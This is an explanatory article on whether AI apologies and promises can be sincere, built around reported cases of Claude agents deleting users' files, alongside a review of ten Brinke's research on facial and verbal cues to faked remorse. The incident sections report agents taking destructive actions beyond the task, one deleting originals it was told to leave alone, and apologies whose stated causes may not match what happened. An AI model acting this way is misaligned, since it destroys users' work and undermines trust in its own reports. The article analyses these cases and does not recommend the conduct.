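# Cues to Faked Remorse and the Sincerity of AI Apologies and Promises

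## What an AI apology claims and what would make it sincere

An AI apology is a statement in which an AI system admits a fault and expresses regret for it, often with an offer of repair or a promise not to repeat it. Chatbots apologise often, as do AI agents, which can run commands and change files on a user's computer. A person's sincere apology comes from remorse, which is distress at having done wrong together with a wish to repair the harm and not repeat it. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues found that people who fake remorse show a wider and faster-changing range of emotions, and hesitate more in speech, than people who feel it. Whether an AI system could show similar signs of insincerity depends on what would make its apology sincere, and philosophers disagree about that.

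### The Baude case

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted to deleting the final syllabus for his current course and his class notes from 2023. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude admitted this before Baude had noticed anything wrong, then asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, or wanted it to try. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) adds that Claude had found one wrong reference, at pages 484–485, and had not finished the edits he wanted. The apology appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's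 entire*: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Baude recovered everything from Dropbox and published the story as a warning.

An apology of this kind can contain four different claims.

| Claim | Example of wording | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Account | "through my own carelessness" | The system did the act, with the stated effects and for the stated cause |
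| Regret | "I am sorry I did this" | The system has a negative attitude to its own act and to the harm |
| Intention | "I will ask you before I delete anything" | The system now has a plan or resolve that will guide what it does |
| Forecast | "It won't happen again" | The act does not recur, whatever the reason |

Claude's quoted words give an account and at least suggest regret. They contain no promise, though many AI apologies do. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologising machines, lists twelve components of an effective apology. Most of those with factual content fit under account, regret, intention or forecast. Explanation, acceptance of responsibility and awareness of the harm belong to the account. "Reform" is the intention, and "demonstration", meaning follow-through, is the later conduct that a forecast is about. The review's running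 example is a café server, Taylor, who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone and says "I will keep my phone away so won't happen again". That sentence combines an intention with a forecast. Taylor can choose to keep the phone away, but whether coffee spills on another book also depends on the tray, the floor and the other customers.

### How the claims come apart

The apology's account of what happened is its easiest claim to check, though some parts are much easier than others. Anyone with access to Baude's Dropbox could confirm which files disappeared. The state of those files is nearly as easy to check, but reports of what Claude wrote about it differ. In Sina's report, Claude wrote that the files had not yet been restored, while in the Polish translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), it wrote that they could not be. Baude's recovery of the files fits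 the Chinese wording and would contradict the Polish, so a small difference in an apology's wording can determine whether it is accurate.

The cause of the loss is harder to confirm. In a person, "carelessness" means failing to be attentive when one could have been. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or what interface gave it access to his files. A misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools or permissions wider than Baude intended could each explain the loss, and "carelessness" is a poor description of a software bug. The public evidence therefore doesn't confirm the claim of carelessness, which is the most quotable part of the apology.

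Two other deletions by Claude show how much these accounts vary. In one, the agent wiped a developer's whole profile directory during a routine backup and wrote "Sorry, typo" (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). In the other, from September 2026, the agent wrote "I broke something", which explains very little, but the developer's story, described in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), does supply a mechanism. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to his working files, and during a clean-up the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. Cross cautions that nobody has independently verified the story, but it has the form a useful account needs, because someone could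 check it by inspecting the folders.

An accurate account does not require regret, since a backup program's log could have listed Baude's missing files just as correctly. People who are truly sorry can also give inaccurate accounts, because they are often wrong about why they acted as they did.

The intention behind a promise is also separate from the forecast that the promise will be kept. Mendoza's *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* argues that a speaker's sincere intention does not guarantee that the speaker can carry out the promised act. If we assume for now that the agent had intentions, the September deletion would be an example, because the agent could have fully intended to spare the originals and still followed a pointer it did not recognise. Conversely, if Baude gives Claude permission to read his notes but not to change them, the forecast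 "I won't delete your notes again" becomes very safe regardless of what Claude intends.

Part of the trouble is that the sentence "I will not delete your files again" may be a promise or a prediction. The philosopher John Searle explains the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists may end up identical, but the men have to correct mistakes differently. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct the mistake by changing the word. If the shopper was supposed to buy bacon, he can't correct his mistake by editing his list. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's words have to match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match the words. A prediction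 is like the detective's list and a promise is like the shopper's, so a system that deletes the files again and then says its estimate was off has treated its promise as a prediction.

### What a language model carries forward

Claude is a language model, and how such models work affects what it can promise. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To produce a reply, software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it gets from input to prediction. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human writing, which includes many apologies.

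After pretraining, a model will continue a text in any voice. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model reliably answers as one character, a helpful assistant with a name and a manner. It also shapes how quickly the assistant apologises and in what tone. One should therefore expect a humble, well-formed apology from such a system after an error, whatever else is or isn't happening inside it.

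As the model processes text, it produces activations, which are temporary numbers that vary with the text. If anything in the model corresponds to regret at the moment of apology, it has to be in those activations.

A model's context is the text it can see while it answers. For an agent like the one Baude used, this normally includes the user's request, the agent's earlier messages, the commands it has run and the contents of files it has opened. Writing "I won't do this again" adds that sentence to the context, where it can affect what the model does for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A new conversation starts without that sentence, and the model still has whatever tendencies led to the deletion, because its weights are the same. The same model is also serving other people in separate conversations that don't mention Baude's syllabus.

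Some products get around this by saving notes from one conversation and loading them into the next. A user can also write "never delete files without asking" into a file that the agent reads whenever it starts work, and the developer can train a later version on examples of the failure. Somebody has to set up each of these, and a promise alone does not do that. A promise can also be lost within a very long conversation, because the software may shorten or drop older text.

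The word "I" is less clear in an AI's promise than it usually is in a person's. It might refer to the system in this one conversation, the assistant character wherever it appears, a particular set of weights, or the product the company will still be selling under the same name next year. As a forecast of behavior, the promise may be quite good for the next hour and worthless for the next month. Anyone judging such a promise needs to know what "I" refers to before asking whether the promise is sincere.

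### When would the apology be sincere?

The standard philosophical account comes from speech-act theory, the study of what people do in saying things, which J. L. Austin founded and Searle developed. Searle holds that making a statement expresses a belief, promising expresses an intention, and apologising expresses regret. The speaker expresses the state even without having it, which is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds odd. The sincerity condition is that the speaker actually has the state. An insincere promise is still a promise on this view, though some philosophers deny it. Austin called a promise made with no intention of keeping it an abuse, and an attempt that fails to perform the act at all, such as naming a ship without the authority to name it, a misfire (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Speech Acts*).

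Under speech-act theory, each of Claude's claims is sincere only if Claude has the matching mental state. The account and the forecast are sincere if Claude believes them, even if they are false. The apology requires regret, and the promise requires intention. One can check the account against the files and the forecast against later events, but one can test for regret and intention only with an independent way to establish what state the system is in. Speech-act theorists wrote about human speakers, so they could assume that such states exist.

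The theory also sets conditions that come before sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can promise only what lies in the future and under one's control, and apologise only for what has already happened and was in some sense under one's control. If a faulty tool deleted Baude's notes, Claude apologised for something closer to an accident than to a lapse. And if nothing said in one conversation carries over to the next, a promise about all future conversations looks more like a misfire than a lie. "I will ask before deleting anything else in this session" is a better promise because it avoids this problem and the user can check it the same afternoon.

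The philosopher Nick Smith sets a more demanding standard in *I Was Wrong* (2008). He describes an ideal, the categorical apology, that most real apologies meet only in part. The offender and victim agree on a detailed record of what happened. The offender accepts blame, names each harm and the moral principle it violated, and has the standing to apologise, which rules out apologies by proxy. The offender also regrets the act as a moral failure, offers redress, and reforms, proving the reform by resisting later opportunities to do the same thing. Whether an apology meets this standard therefore depends partly on what the offender does after making it.

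By this measure Claude's apology is mixed. It contributed to a factual record without being asked, identified the lost files, and raised the question of recovery. Claude's standing to apologize is doubtful, because the blame might lie with Claude, with the company that built it, or partly with the user who gave it access. Whether it will reform is also doubtful, for the reasons about memory just described. With Smith's account, an observer can check the record now and the follow-through over time, and the follow-through also gives indirect evidence of intention. The account doesn't make regret, or the emotions he thinks should go with it, any easier to verify. It is useful in practice because it allows an apology to be valuable as a record of damage even when its promise is worth very little.

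Others think that asking about the system's regret is a mistake, because a language model has no states to express. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), described such a model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning. Searle, who wrote the sincerity condition, had already given the best-known general argument in 1980 that running a program is never enough for having a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, who could give perfectly good answers without understanding any of them. If he is right, no machine can meet the sincerity condition just by running the right program.

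On the view that an AI has no regret because it was trained to predict text, its apology could be called insincere, since it expresses regret that is not there. It could also be called no apology at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who sings "I promise to meet you tomorrow for lunch" in the shower, which makes no promise because the singer does not mean it. On either reading, there is no hidden state behind the display for an observer to detect. The apology's account of what happened and its forecast of future behaviour can still be accurate or inaccurate, as a thermometer reading can, with no mind behind them. The view's weak point is that it infers what a model contains from how the model learned. Training a system to predict text does not by itself settle what internal organisation the system developed in getting good at that task.

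Functionalists hold that a state counts as regret because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. A state in Claude would be regret if it arose from recognising the harm and pushed Claude to admit the act, repair the damage and avoid similar acts. A state would be an intention if it steered Claude's later choices and persisted despite competing pressures. Many functionalists would treat whether Claude feels anything as a separate, open question. This is the only position on which all four claims, including regret and intention, are testable in principle, and interpretability researchers have begun to look inside models for states that play these roles.

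The test is harder than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a model writing as a contrite assistant must represent contrition whether or not it has any, just as a novelist who writes a repentant murderer must represent repentance without repenting. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related point in 2023 when they proposed treating a chatbot's talk about itself as role play. Finding a regret-like pattern in the activations would therefore not be enough. The pattern would also have to affect what the system itself does next in the way regret does. Second, human regret lasts, and much of its use lies in changing what the person does on the next occasion. If Claude's state stops having effects when the conversation closes, then by the functionalist's standard it is a small part of what people mean by regret.

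Baude, who has a syllabus to protect, might reasonably say that none of this matters and that he only wants to know whether it will happen again. This reliability view has a basis in the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. If people merely rely on AI systems in this way, regret is irrelevant to judging an apology, and intention matters only so far as it helps to predict behaviour. The apology's central claim is then its forecast, which users can test by counting failures. Its account of what went wrong is still useful, because a correct cause tells the user what to fix. Without forming any opinion about Claude's mind, a user can follow Cross's recommendations to give an agent write access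 only to the files a task requires, which makes another deletion less likely, and to keep backups where the agent cannot reach them, which makes a deletion less harmful.

The view also gives a reason to be wary of apologies that win people's trust. Harland and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may see a system that apologises as more trustworthy and easier to work with, and they warn that too much trust puts users at risk. An apology that raises trust without a change in the system's behaviour leaves the user worse off than no apology would.

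Counting failures also has limits, as the September deletion shows. InternetUA reports that the developer had given the agent eleven recovery tasks and that the first ten went without a problem. That record would have supported a confident forecast for the eleventh, but it did not show whether the agent checked where a folder led before deleting its contents, which the developer needed to know. That is a question about how the system chooses its actions, and it is close to what people are asking about when they ask what someone intends.

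## How genuine and faked remorse differed in ten Brinke's study

Judges and parole boards regularly have to decide what a person feels and intends from how that person looks and talks. An offender who seems remorseful may get a shorter sentence or an earlier release, so offenders have good reason to seem remorseful even when they aren't. Ten Brinke and her colleagues tested whether faked remorse differs visibly from genuine remorse. They expected it would because of a nineteenth-century theory about the face.

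### Why a hidden feeling might show

In an 1862 book, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne described using electric currents to contract individual muscles in people's faces. He concluded that a smile of real pleasure uses two muscles. One pulls up the corners of the mouth, and anyone can contract it at will. The other circles the eye and raises the cheek, and Duchenne believed that only real pleasure would move it.

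Charles Darwin drew on this work ten years later. He observed that an angry man may control his body while the facial muscles "least obedient to the will" give him away. Ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, divide Darwin's idea into two proposals, which psychologists together call the inhibition hypothesis. The first is that people cannot completely suppress some of the facial movements that go with a strong emotion, and the second is that they cannot produce some of those movements on purpose. Someone faking remorse could therefore show amusement or contempt that they are trying to hide, which psychologists call leakage, or get the expression of sadness wrong.

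Leakage requires that a person feel something different from what they display and be unable to fully control some part of their expression. A faker who feels nothing has nothing to leak, although the performance may still look wrong. In *Darwin the Detective*, ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) therefore warn that psychopathic people are unlikely to leak emotion, and that a face without suspicious signs does not rule out deception.

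The theory has some support from anatomy. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, describe separate neural systems for voluntary and spontaneous facial movements. When people try to control an expression while feeling something else, the two systems compete. People also have finer voluntary control over the lower face, which they need for chewing and talking, than over the forehead, so a faked expression should fail in the upper face first.

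The American psychologist Paul Ekman did more than anyone to turn these ideas into a method of detecting lies. In one of his experiments, nurses tried to hide their disgust behind a smile, but they smiled only with the lower face, without the movement around the eyes that Duchenne had associated with pleasure. Ekman called this a masking smile.

Faking remorse may also disturb speech, because a liar usually has to hold back the truth, invent a plausible alternative and monitor their own face and voice while talking. Psychologists call this mental effort cognitive load, and they expect it to cause slower speech, longer pauses and more hesitations such as "um" and "er", which give the speaker time to think. Hesitation is weaker evidence of a hidden feeling than a leaked expression would be, because it shows only that the speaker is finding something difficult. A sincere person may also hesitate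 when describing a painful memory or trying not to offend the listener.

Finally, a faker may overcompensate, putting on a stronger or fuller display than a sincere person would in order to convince others. Ten Brinke and Porter give the example of liars who know that people associate lying with looking away, and so stare at the listener for too long. Others try so hard not to fidget that they become rigid.

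Ten Brinke and colleagues also tested the theory about facial muscles on 52 people who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. Half of them had already killed the relative and were later convicted on overwhelming physical evidence, such as DNA. The researchers recorded which muscles moved in every thirtieth of a second of each appeal.

| Movement seen during the appeal | Genuine pleaders (of 26) | Deceptive pleaders (of 26) |
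|---|---|---|
| Corners of the mouth pulled down, as in sadness | 22 | 13 |
| Whole brow raised, as in surprise | 4 | 14 |
| Masking smile | 5 | 15 |

Sadness raises only the inner ends of the eyebrows. The killers often raised the whole brow, which the researchers interpret as a clumsy attempt to look sad. They interpret the killers' smiles as an attempt to hide another emotion, because the muscle around the eye was mostly inactive.

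The results mostly fit the theory. But if sincere grief raises the inner brow in a way that fakers can't copy, that movement alone should have been more common among the genuine pleaders, and it was not. Fourteen of the 26 deceptive pleaders were the victim's spouse or partner, while none of the genuine pleaders were, and most of the genuine pleaders were parents looking for a child. Some of the difference in facial expressions could therefore come from whether the pleader had lost a child or a partner.

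### What the study recorded

For *Crocodile Tears* (2012), ten Brinke, MacDonald and colleagues filmed 31 Canadian undergraduates describing wrongs they had really committed. The students' remorse was genuine in some accounts and faked in others.

The students described true events in both kinds of account. In most research on lying, the liar has to make up facts, and the difficulty of inventing them may explain much of what observers notice. In the faked accounts here, the students could still describe what they had done from memory and only had to fake the feeling, so the study resembles an insincere apology more closely than an experiment about false alibis would.

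A study of remorse depends on what participants report about their own feelings, because no outside record can show whether a student is sorry. In the research on missing relatives, by contrast, investigators could use blood, phone records and security footage to establish who was lying. Some students may have been less sorry than they believed, and some of those faking remorse may have felt a little of it once they started talking about what they had done. These errors would make genuine and faked accounts more alike and the cues harder to find.

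Summaries of the study differ on whether it compared two groups of students or two accounts by the same students. The press releases contrast students who faked remorse with students who were sorry. The paper's abstract contrasts what participants did "while expressing deceptive relative to genuine remorse", which fits a design where each student gave both kinds of account. The second design is much better for studying hesitation, because some people say "um" far more than others, and comparing two accounts by the same student removes that difference.

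The researchers coded the videos frame by frame. In the group's method, a trained coder decides which emotion, if any, the upper face shows in each frame, then goes through the video again for the lower face. The possible emotions are happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger, surprise and contempt, which Ekman and others regard as universal. Coding the two halves separately matters because leaked expressions tend to appear in only one of them. If a student had a sad brow and a slight smirk, for example, a single code for the whole face would miss one or the other.

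This method is quicker than the Facial Action Coding System, Ekman's catalogue of individual muscle movements, but it loses information. If a coder enters "surprise", the data don't show whether the student was startled or had raised the whole brow in a poor imitation of sadness. *Darwin the Detective* used Ekman's system because the group's earlier coding of the television appeals could not show which muscles had failed.

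The coding also involves judgement. In that study of muscles, a second coder checked a quarter of the videos, and the two agreed on whether a movement was present in about 79 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the movement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. These are respectable figures for trained people studying slowed video, but someone watching a live apology would have far less information to judge from.

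The team analysed nearly 300,000 frames of the students' accounts. At 30 frames a second, the rate the group used in its other work, that is about two and three-quarter hours of video. Analysing it took a lot of work, but the sample was only 31 people, all university students, and neighbouring frames of one face are almost identical.

### Emotional turbulence

The researchers coded expressions frame by frame, recording how often each appeared and in what order. They used the order to look for emotional turbulence, ten Brinke's term for moving directly from one emotional expression to another without returning to neutral.

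According to Medical Xpress' *Crocodile tears don't fool us all* (2011), which carried the publisher's announcement of the study, the researchers first sorted the expressions into three categories: positive (happiness), negative (sadness, fear, anger, contempt and disgust) and neutral (surprise and faces that showed no emotion). They then used sequential analysis to count how often an expression in one category was followed by one in another.

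The figures below show how this works for two imaginary accounts, one sincere and one faked. The figures are invented and do not come from the study.

| Change of expression (invented figures) | Sincere account | Faked account |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 18 | 12 |
| Negative to positive | 2 | 8 |
| Positive to neutral | 3 | 5 |
| Positive to negative | 1 | 7 |
| Neutral to negative | 19 | 13 |
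| Neutral to positive | 2 | 4 |

Each imaginary speaker moves out of a negative expression 20 times. The sincere speaker returns to neutral 18 times, or 90 percent, and the faker 12 times, or 60 percent. Direct swings between positive and negative, in either direction, make up 3 of the sincere speaker's 45 changes and 15 of the faker's 49. An observer who counted only negative expressions could not tell the two apart, because they differ in which expression follows a negative one.

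Students in ten Brinke's study were more likely to go straight from a negative expression to another emotion when they were faking remorse, whereas when they were sincere they tended to pass through a neutral expression first. Ten Brinke told UBC Okanagan News, her university's news service, that this turbulence appeared particularly in the lower face.

Turbulence partly depends on how many emotions a person shows. The imaginary faker smiles 12 times and the sincere speaker 4 times. Of the faker's 29 changes into something other than a negative expression, 12, or about 41 percent, are smiles. If the order of expressions were random, about 8 of the 20 negative expressions would be followed by a smile, which matches the table, so the faker's extra turbulence could come entirely from the extra smiles.

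Sequential analysis can allow for this by comparing each count with the number expected from how common each expression is. Brian O'Connor, one of the study's authors, had already written software that does this. The problem remains for anyone judging by eye. A person who shows many emotions will usually switch between them often, so the variety and the switching are not independent signs of faking.

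Counting surprise as neutral also affects the result. If a student trying to look sad raised the whole brow, as many of the killers did, a coder would probably have recorded surprise. A change from that failed attempt at sadness to a smile would then count as a change from neutral to positive, which is not turbulence. The analysis may therefore have missed some turbulence in the upper face, where the theory predicts that faked expressions fail first.

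### Which emotions the fakers showed

Students who faked remorse showed more of the seven emotions than students who were sorry. Accounts of the study differ on which extra emotions the fakers showed. Ten Brinke told UBC Okanagan News that the fakers were more likely to show anger and contempt, and that the sincere students showed neither. Some later summaries list happiness and surprise instead, and attribute the surprise to a failed attempt to show sadness.

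Ten Brinke's own description is the better guide, because she led the study and described it the week it came out. She and Porter also found happiness in the lower face and surprise in the upper face in the televised appeals, and explained the surprise the same way, so the later summaries may have mixed up the two studies. Both descriptions could still be right, however, because a wider range of emotions could include all four. The faked accounts must have included some happiness, because they swung directly between positive and negative emotions, and happiness is the only positive emotion on the list.

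Anger and contempt make sense as signs of missing remorse, because people who feel no remorse for hurting someone often think that the person deserved it. A student describing an act of revenge might still be angry at the victim, and the anger could show through a display of sorrow. But the wrongs people regret may also differ in kind from those they don't, and the student might have looked just as angry when describing the revenge with no attempt to seem sorry. Comparing genuine remorse with faked remorse cannot separate the effect of faking from the effect of talking about an act that one does not regret. Separating the two would also require having students describe an unregretted act without pretending to be sorry.

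### Hesitation, and the cues that failed

The students hesitated more in speech when their remorse was false. They were describing real events, so they did not have to invent a story. The simplest explanation is that it took effort to find words for a feeling they did not have while keeping their faces sad. They may also have thought less about these events. People go over the things they regret, and a student who had done so often might describe the event more fluently for that reason alone.

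The team also examined other features of speech and body language, but of these, the abstract lists only hesitation as a difference. The abstract also does not give the size of any of the differences. A difference can be statistically reliable but too small to help someone judge a single apology, so the finding that fakers hesitated more on average does not establish how suspicious to be of a person who says "um" several times.

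Microexpressions, the best known of Ekman's proposed signs of lying, did not distinguish sincere students from those faking remorse. A microexpression is an emotional expression that appears and disappears, usually too fast to notice. Two researchers found the first examples in the 1960s when they slowed down films of psychotherapy and saw a patient's face go from a smile to a grimace and back within a few frames. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen later proposed that such expressions reveal emotions a person is trying to hide, and popular books and television made the idea famous.

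Matsumoto and Hwang report that microexpressions appeared in less than 20 percent of the students' accounts and did not distinguish genuine from feigned remorse. In the televised appeals, microexpressions were also rare and about equally common among killers and genuine relatives. In an earlier laboratory study by Porter and ten Brinke, only about 22 percent of participants produced any microexpressions, and these made up 2 percent of all expressions coded. Some occurred when people were showing emotions they really felt.

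Matsumoto and Hwang think these studies may have used too strict a definition. All of them counted only expressions lasting between 0.04 and 0.2 seconds, limits that no one had established by measurement. Ordinary felt expressions last at least 0.5 seconds, so Matsumoto and Hwang counted anything up to that length. They filmed 77 people going through a mock security checkpoint, some of whom had to hide that they were about to take a cheque for $100. Negative expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished the liars from the others.

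Slightly longer expressions might have separated the students too. But Matsumoto and Hwang describe their study as exploratory, and they tried several time limits, which makes it more likely that one would work by chance. Their participants were also hiding a plan, and may have feared discovery in a way that a student faking regret does not. The only direct evidence here about remorse is that microexpressions don't help.

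### Leakage or overcompensation?

Ten Brinke and her colleagues interpret faked remorse as a mixture of deliberate false expressions and involuntary real ones. In their view, the turbulence arises because a faker puts on sadness, involuntarily shows another emotion, and then covers it with sadness again. This explanation is plausible, but the data fit some parts of it better than others.

Anger and contempt are the best evidence for leakage. Nobody trying to look sorry would choose to look contemptuous, so contempt during an apology is unlikely to be part of the performance. Anger is less certain evidence because people lower their brows in both anger and sadness. A coder might record anger when a student had tried to look sad but moved only some of the right muscles.

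A smile is more ambiguous. It could be leaked amusement or relief at getting away with something, a masking smile meant to hide contempt, or the embarrassed smile of a student who knows the performance is going badly. Only leaked amusement or relief would reveal how the student felt about the wrong itself. Coding which muscles were active could help identify a masking smile, but coding the lower face only as "happiness" cannot.

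If surprise did distinguish the fakers, it would not support either leakage or overcompensation very well. The researchers interpreted the killers' raised brows as a failed attempt to look sad. On that interpretation, a faker who looks surprised is not revealing a real feeling, and is not necessarily displaying more emotion than a sincere person would.

Overcompensation and leakage could each explain the wider range of emotion. A person trying to convince others may put more into the performance, and each real feeling that slips out adds another emotion. Turbulence also fits both explanations. If a student's sad expression turns directly into a smile, the sadness could be false and the smile real, or the student could have felt a moment of genuine discomfort and covered it with a smile.

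The location of the turbulence slightly favours deliberate performance over leakage as the explanation. The turbulence was clearest in the lower face, which people control best, whereas leakage theory predicts that control should fail first in the upper face. This evidence is weak because counting surprise as neutral may have hidden turbulence in the brow, and because the positive category depends on smiles, which are easiest to see around the mouth.

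One way to separate the two explanations is to ask people who really are sorry to exaggerate their remorse. They aren't hiding a lack of remorse, so anything they share with fakers probably comes from performing. *Exploring remorse behaviors*, a later University of Alabama dissertation, did this with 134 students, who told a story once as they felt it and again while exaggerating or feigning remorse. In the second version they expressed more empathy and made more promises not to do it again, which looks like overcompensation. They also smiled less, whereas leaked amusement would have made them smile more. The differences were small, however, and in *The elusive moral construct* (2018) Baker could not identify any behavioural cues to remorse, which she attributed to the low stakes of her experiments.

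## How well the cues work when people judge people

Later research gives reason to doubt both that the cues from ten Brinke's study appear in people other than her 31 students and that they are strong enough to notice in a single case. Judges and parole boards could use the cues only if both were true.

### What judges look for

*Exploring remorse behaviors*, the University of Alabama dissertation in which students exaggerated or faked remorse, also compared the stories they told honestly. Most of the 25 behaviours that coders rated rarely appeared, but students who felt remorse were more likely than those who didn't to admit guilt, express empathy and commit to not repeating what they had done.

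Those differences are of limited use because empathy and promises also increased when students exaggerated or feigned remorse. A promise is some evidence against open indifference, because people who feel no remorse and aren't pretending make fewer promises. It doesn't help rule out pretence, and the dissertation questions whether a judge would notice such small differences.

The dissertation also reports a survey of 56 judges. To spot feigned remorse, they most often looked for gaze aversion, which the dissertation describes as unrelated to deception. When assessing remorse in general, they relied less on crying or a bowed head than on facts about the case, such as a criminal record, an admission of guilt or an apology to the victim. Many also compared defendants' words with their conduct before coming to court. That comparison is sounder in principle, because months of conduct are harder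 to fake than a few minutes of sadness. However, the survey recorded only the judges' own accounts of what they did and did not measure their accuracy.

### The televised appeals

A student who fails to convince a researcher loses very little, so the cues might be clearer when more is at stake. Ten Brinke and Porter studied videos of 78 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States making televised appeals about a missing relative, including 35 who had been involved in killing that relative. Fifty-two made a direct request to the abductor, the missing person or the public. The researchers expected the cues to be clearest in these requests, because a killer who makes one is asking for something he knows cannot happen.

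| Feature of the direct appeal | Genuine pleaders (of 26) | Deceptive pleaders (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise in the upper face | 5 people | 15 people |
| Happiness in the lower face | 6 people | 13 people |
| Average length | 48 words | 22 words |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5.2% of words | 13.9% of words |
| Hesitations, such as "um" | 1.3% of words | 1.1% of words |

The first four rows became the study's cues to lying. Two of them, the length of the appeal and the percentage of tentative words, overlap. Multiplying the averages gives roughly three tentative words in a killer's appeal and two and a half in a genuine one, so much of the difference in percentages may come from how short the killers' appeals were. Hesitation did not distinguish the killers, as it had the students who faked remorse.

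Ten Brinke and Porter combined the four cues in a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each cue and uses the total to estimate the probability that a speaker is lying. The model correctly classified 24 of the 26 genuine pleaders and 23 of the 26 killers, or 90.4 percent overall.

That figure describes how well the model fits the people it was built on, because the researchers used the same 52 appeals to find the cues, set their weights and count the correct classifications. Seventeen features of speech, movement and expression occurred often enough to analyse, and with so few people, some could separate the groups by chance. To see how stable the weights were, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples at random from the same people and refitted the model to each. For surprise in the upper face, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly doubling the odds that a speaker is lying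 to multiplying them by more than 100 million. The sample was too small to establish how strongly this cue indicates lying.

The cues that set the killers apart also depended on the part of the video. Over the complete appeals, the killers showed more disgust and less sadness. In the direct requests, the distinguishing cues were surprise and smiling.

A one-day workshop based on the findings raised trainees' accuracy from 46.4 to 80.9 percent. But the test videos featured the same pleaders the researchers had used to derive the cues, so the gain doesn't show that the trainees could recognise a liar in a new case.

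Ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues later tested the cues on new appeals in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025). The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed and could not reject the paper for disappointing results. Only some of the cues reappeared. According to UBC Okanagan News' *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025), the behaviours overall predicted who was lying no better than chance. Ten Brinke concluded that people should not assume that signals found in one group apply to everyone, and that lie detection may need a more personalised approach.

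The appeals involved lies about murder, so this result does not directly refute the findings about remorse. But the remorse study used similar coding on even fewer people, so its cues deserve at least as much caution until they are replicated in a new sample.

### Why promising cues fade

In 2003 the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues combined the results of earlier research on 158 proposed cues to lying. Most of the cues had no reliable connection with lying, as Hartwig and Bond (2014) point out in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*.

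Even the cues that seem to work may be weaker than they look. Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small studies and selective publication have probably inflated many of the published effects, and he uses computer simulations to examine how far they could distort the research. Suppose liars and honest people differ on some cue by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little to see. A study with 26 people in each group will reach statistical significance only if its sample happens to show a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. If journals publish only the significant results, every published study of that cue will exaggerate the difference more than fivefold.

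The communication researcher Timothy Levine similarly complains that cue researchers fit their models too closely to one sample and seldom check them on another. He thinks the best-documented cue is probably that liars give fewer details on average. That cue would help little with ten Brinke's students, because they were all describing real events.

Automated analysis can reach high accuracy while barely detecting lies. In *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2021) trained software on the faces of 12 game-show contestants and tested it on four others. The best of their three programs classified 86.9 percent of the 10,832 test frames correctly. But only 690 of those frames came from lies, so labelling every frame truthful would have scored about 94 percent. Cohen's kappa was 0.08, barely above the 0 expected from chance.

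Studies of similar situations also disagree about which cues matter. Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft found that some behaviours from earlier research on high-stakes lies did separate honest from deceptive pleaders in public appeals. Shen and colleagues report that a study by Wright Whelan's group classified 78 percent of cases correctly by combining cues that included gaze aversion and head shakes. In the direct appeals ten Brinke and Porter studied, the killers looked away 28 percent of the time on average and the genuine pleaders 14 percent, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically reliable. Looking away, the judges' favourite sign of faking, may therefore work in some groups, but a judge cannot know whether the defendant belongs to one of them.

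Researchers disagree about whether a liar's face should move more or less. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, argues that liars under pressure tend to become rigid as they try to control themselves. In one experiment she describes, guilty participants showed far less variation in disgust, fear, sadness and surprise than innocent ones when answering the key questions, a pattern that looks like the opposite of emotional turbulence.

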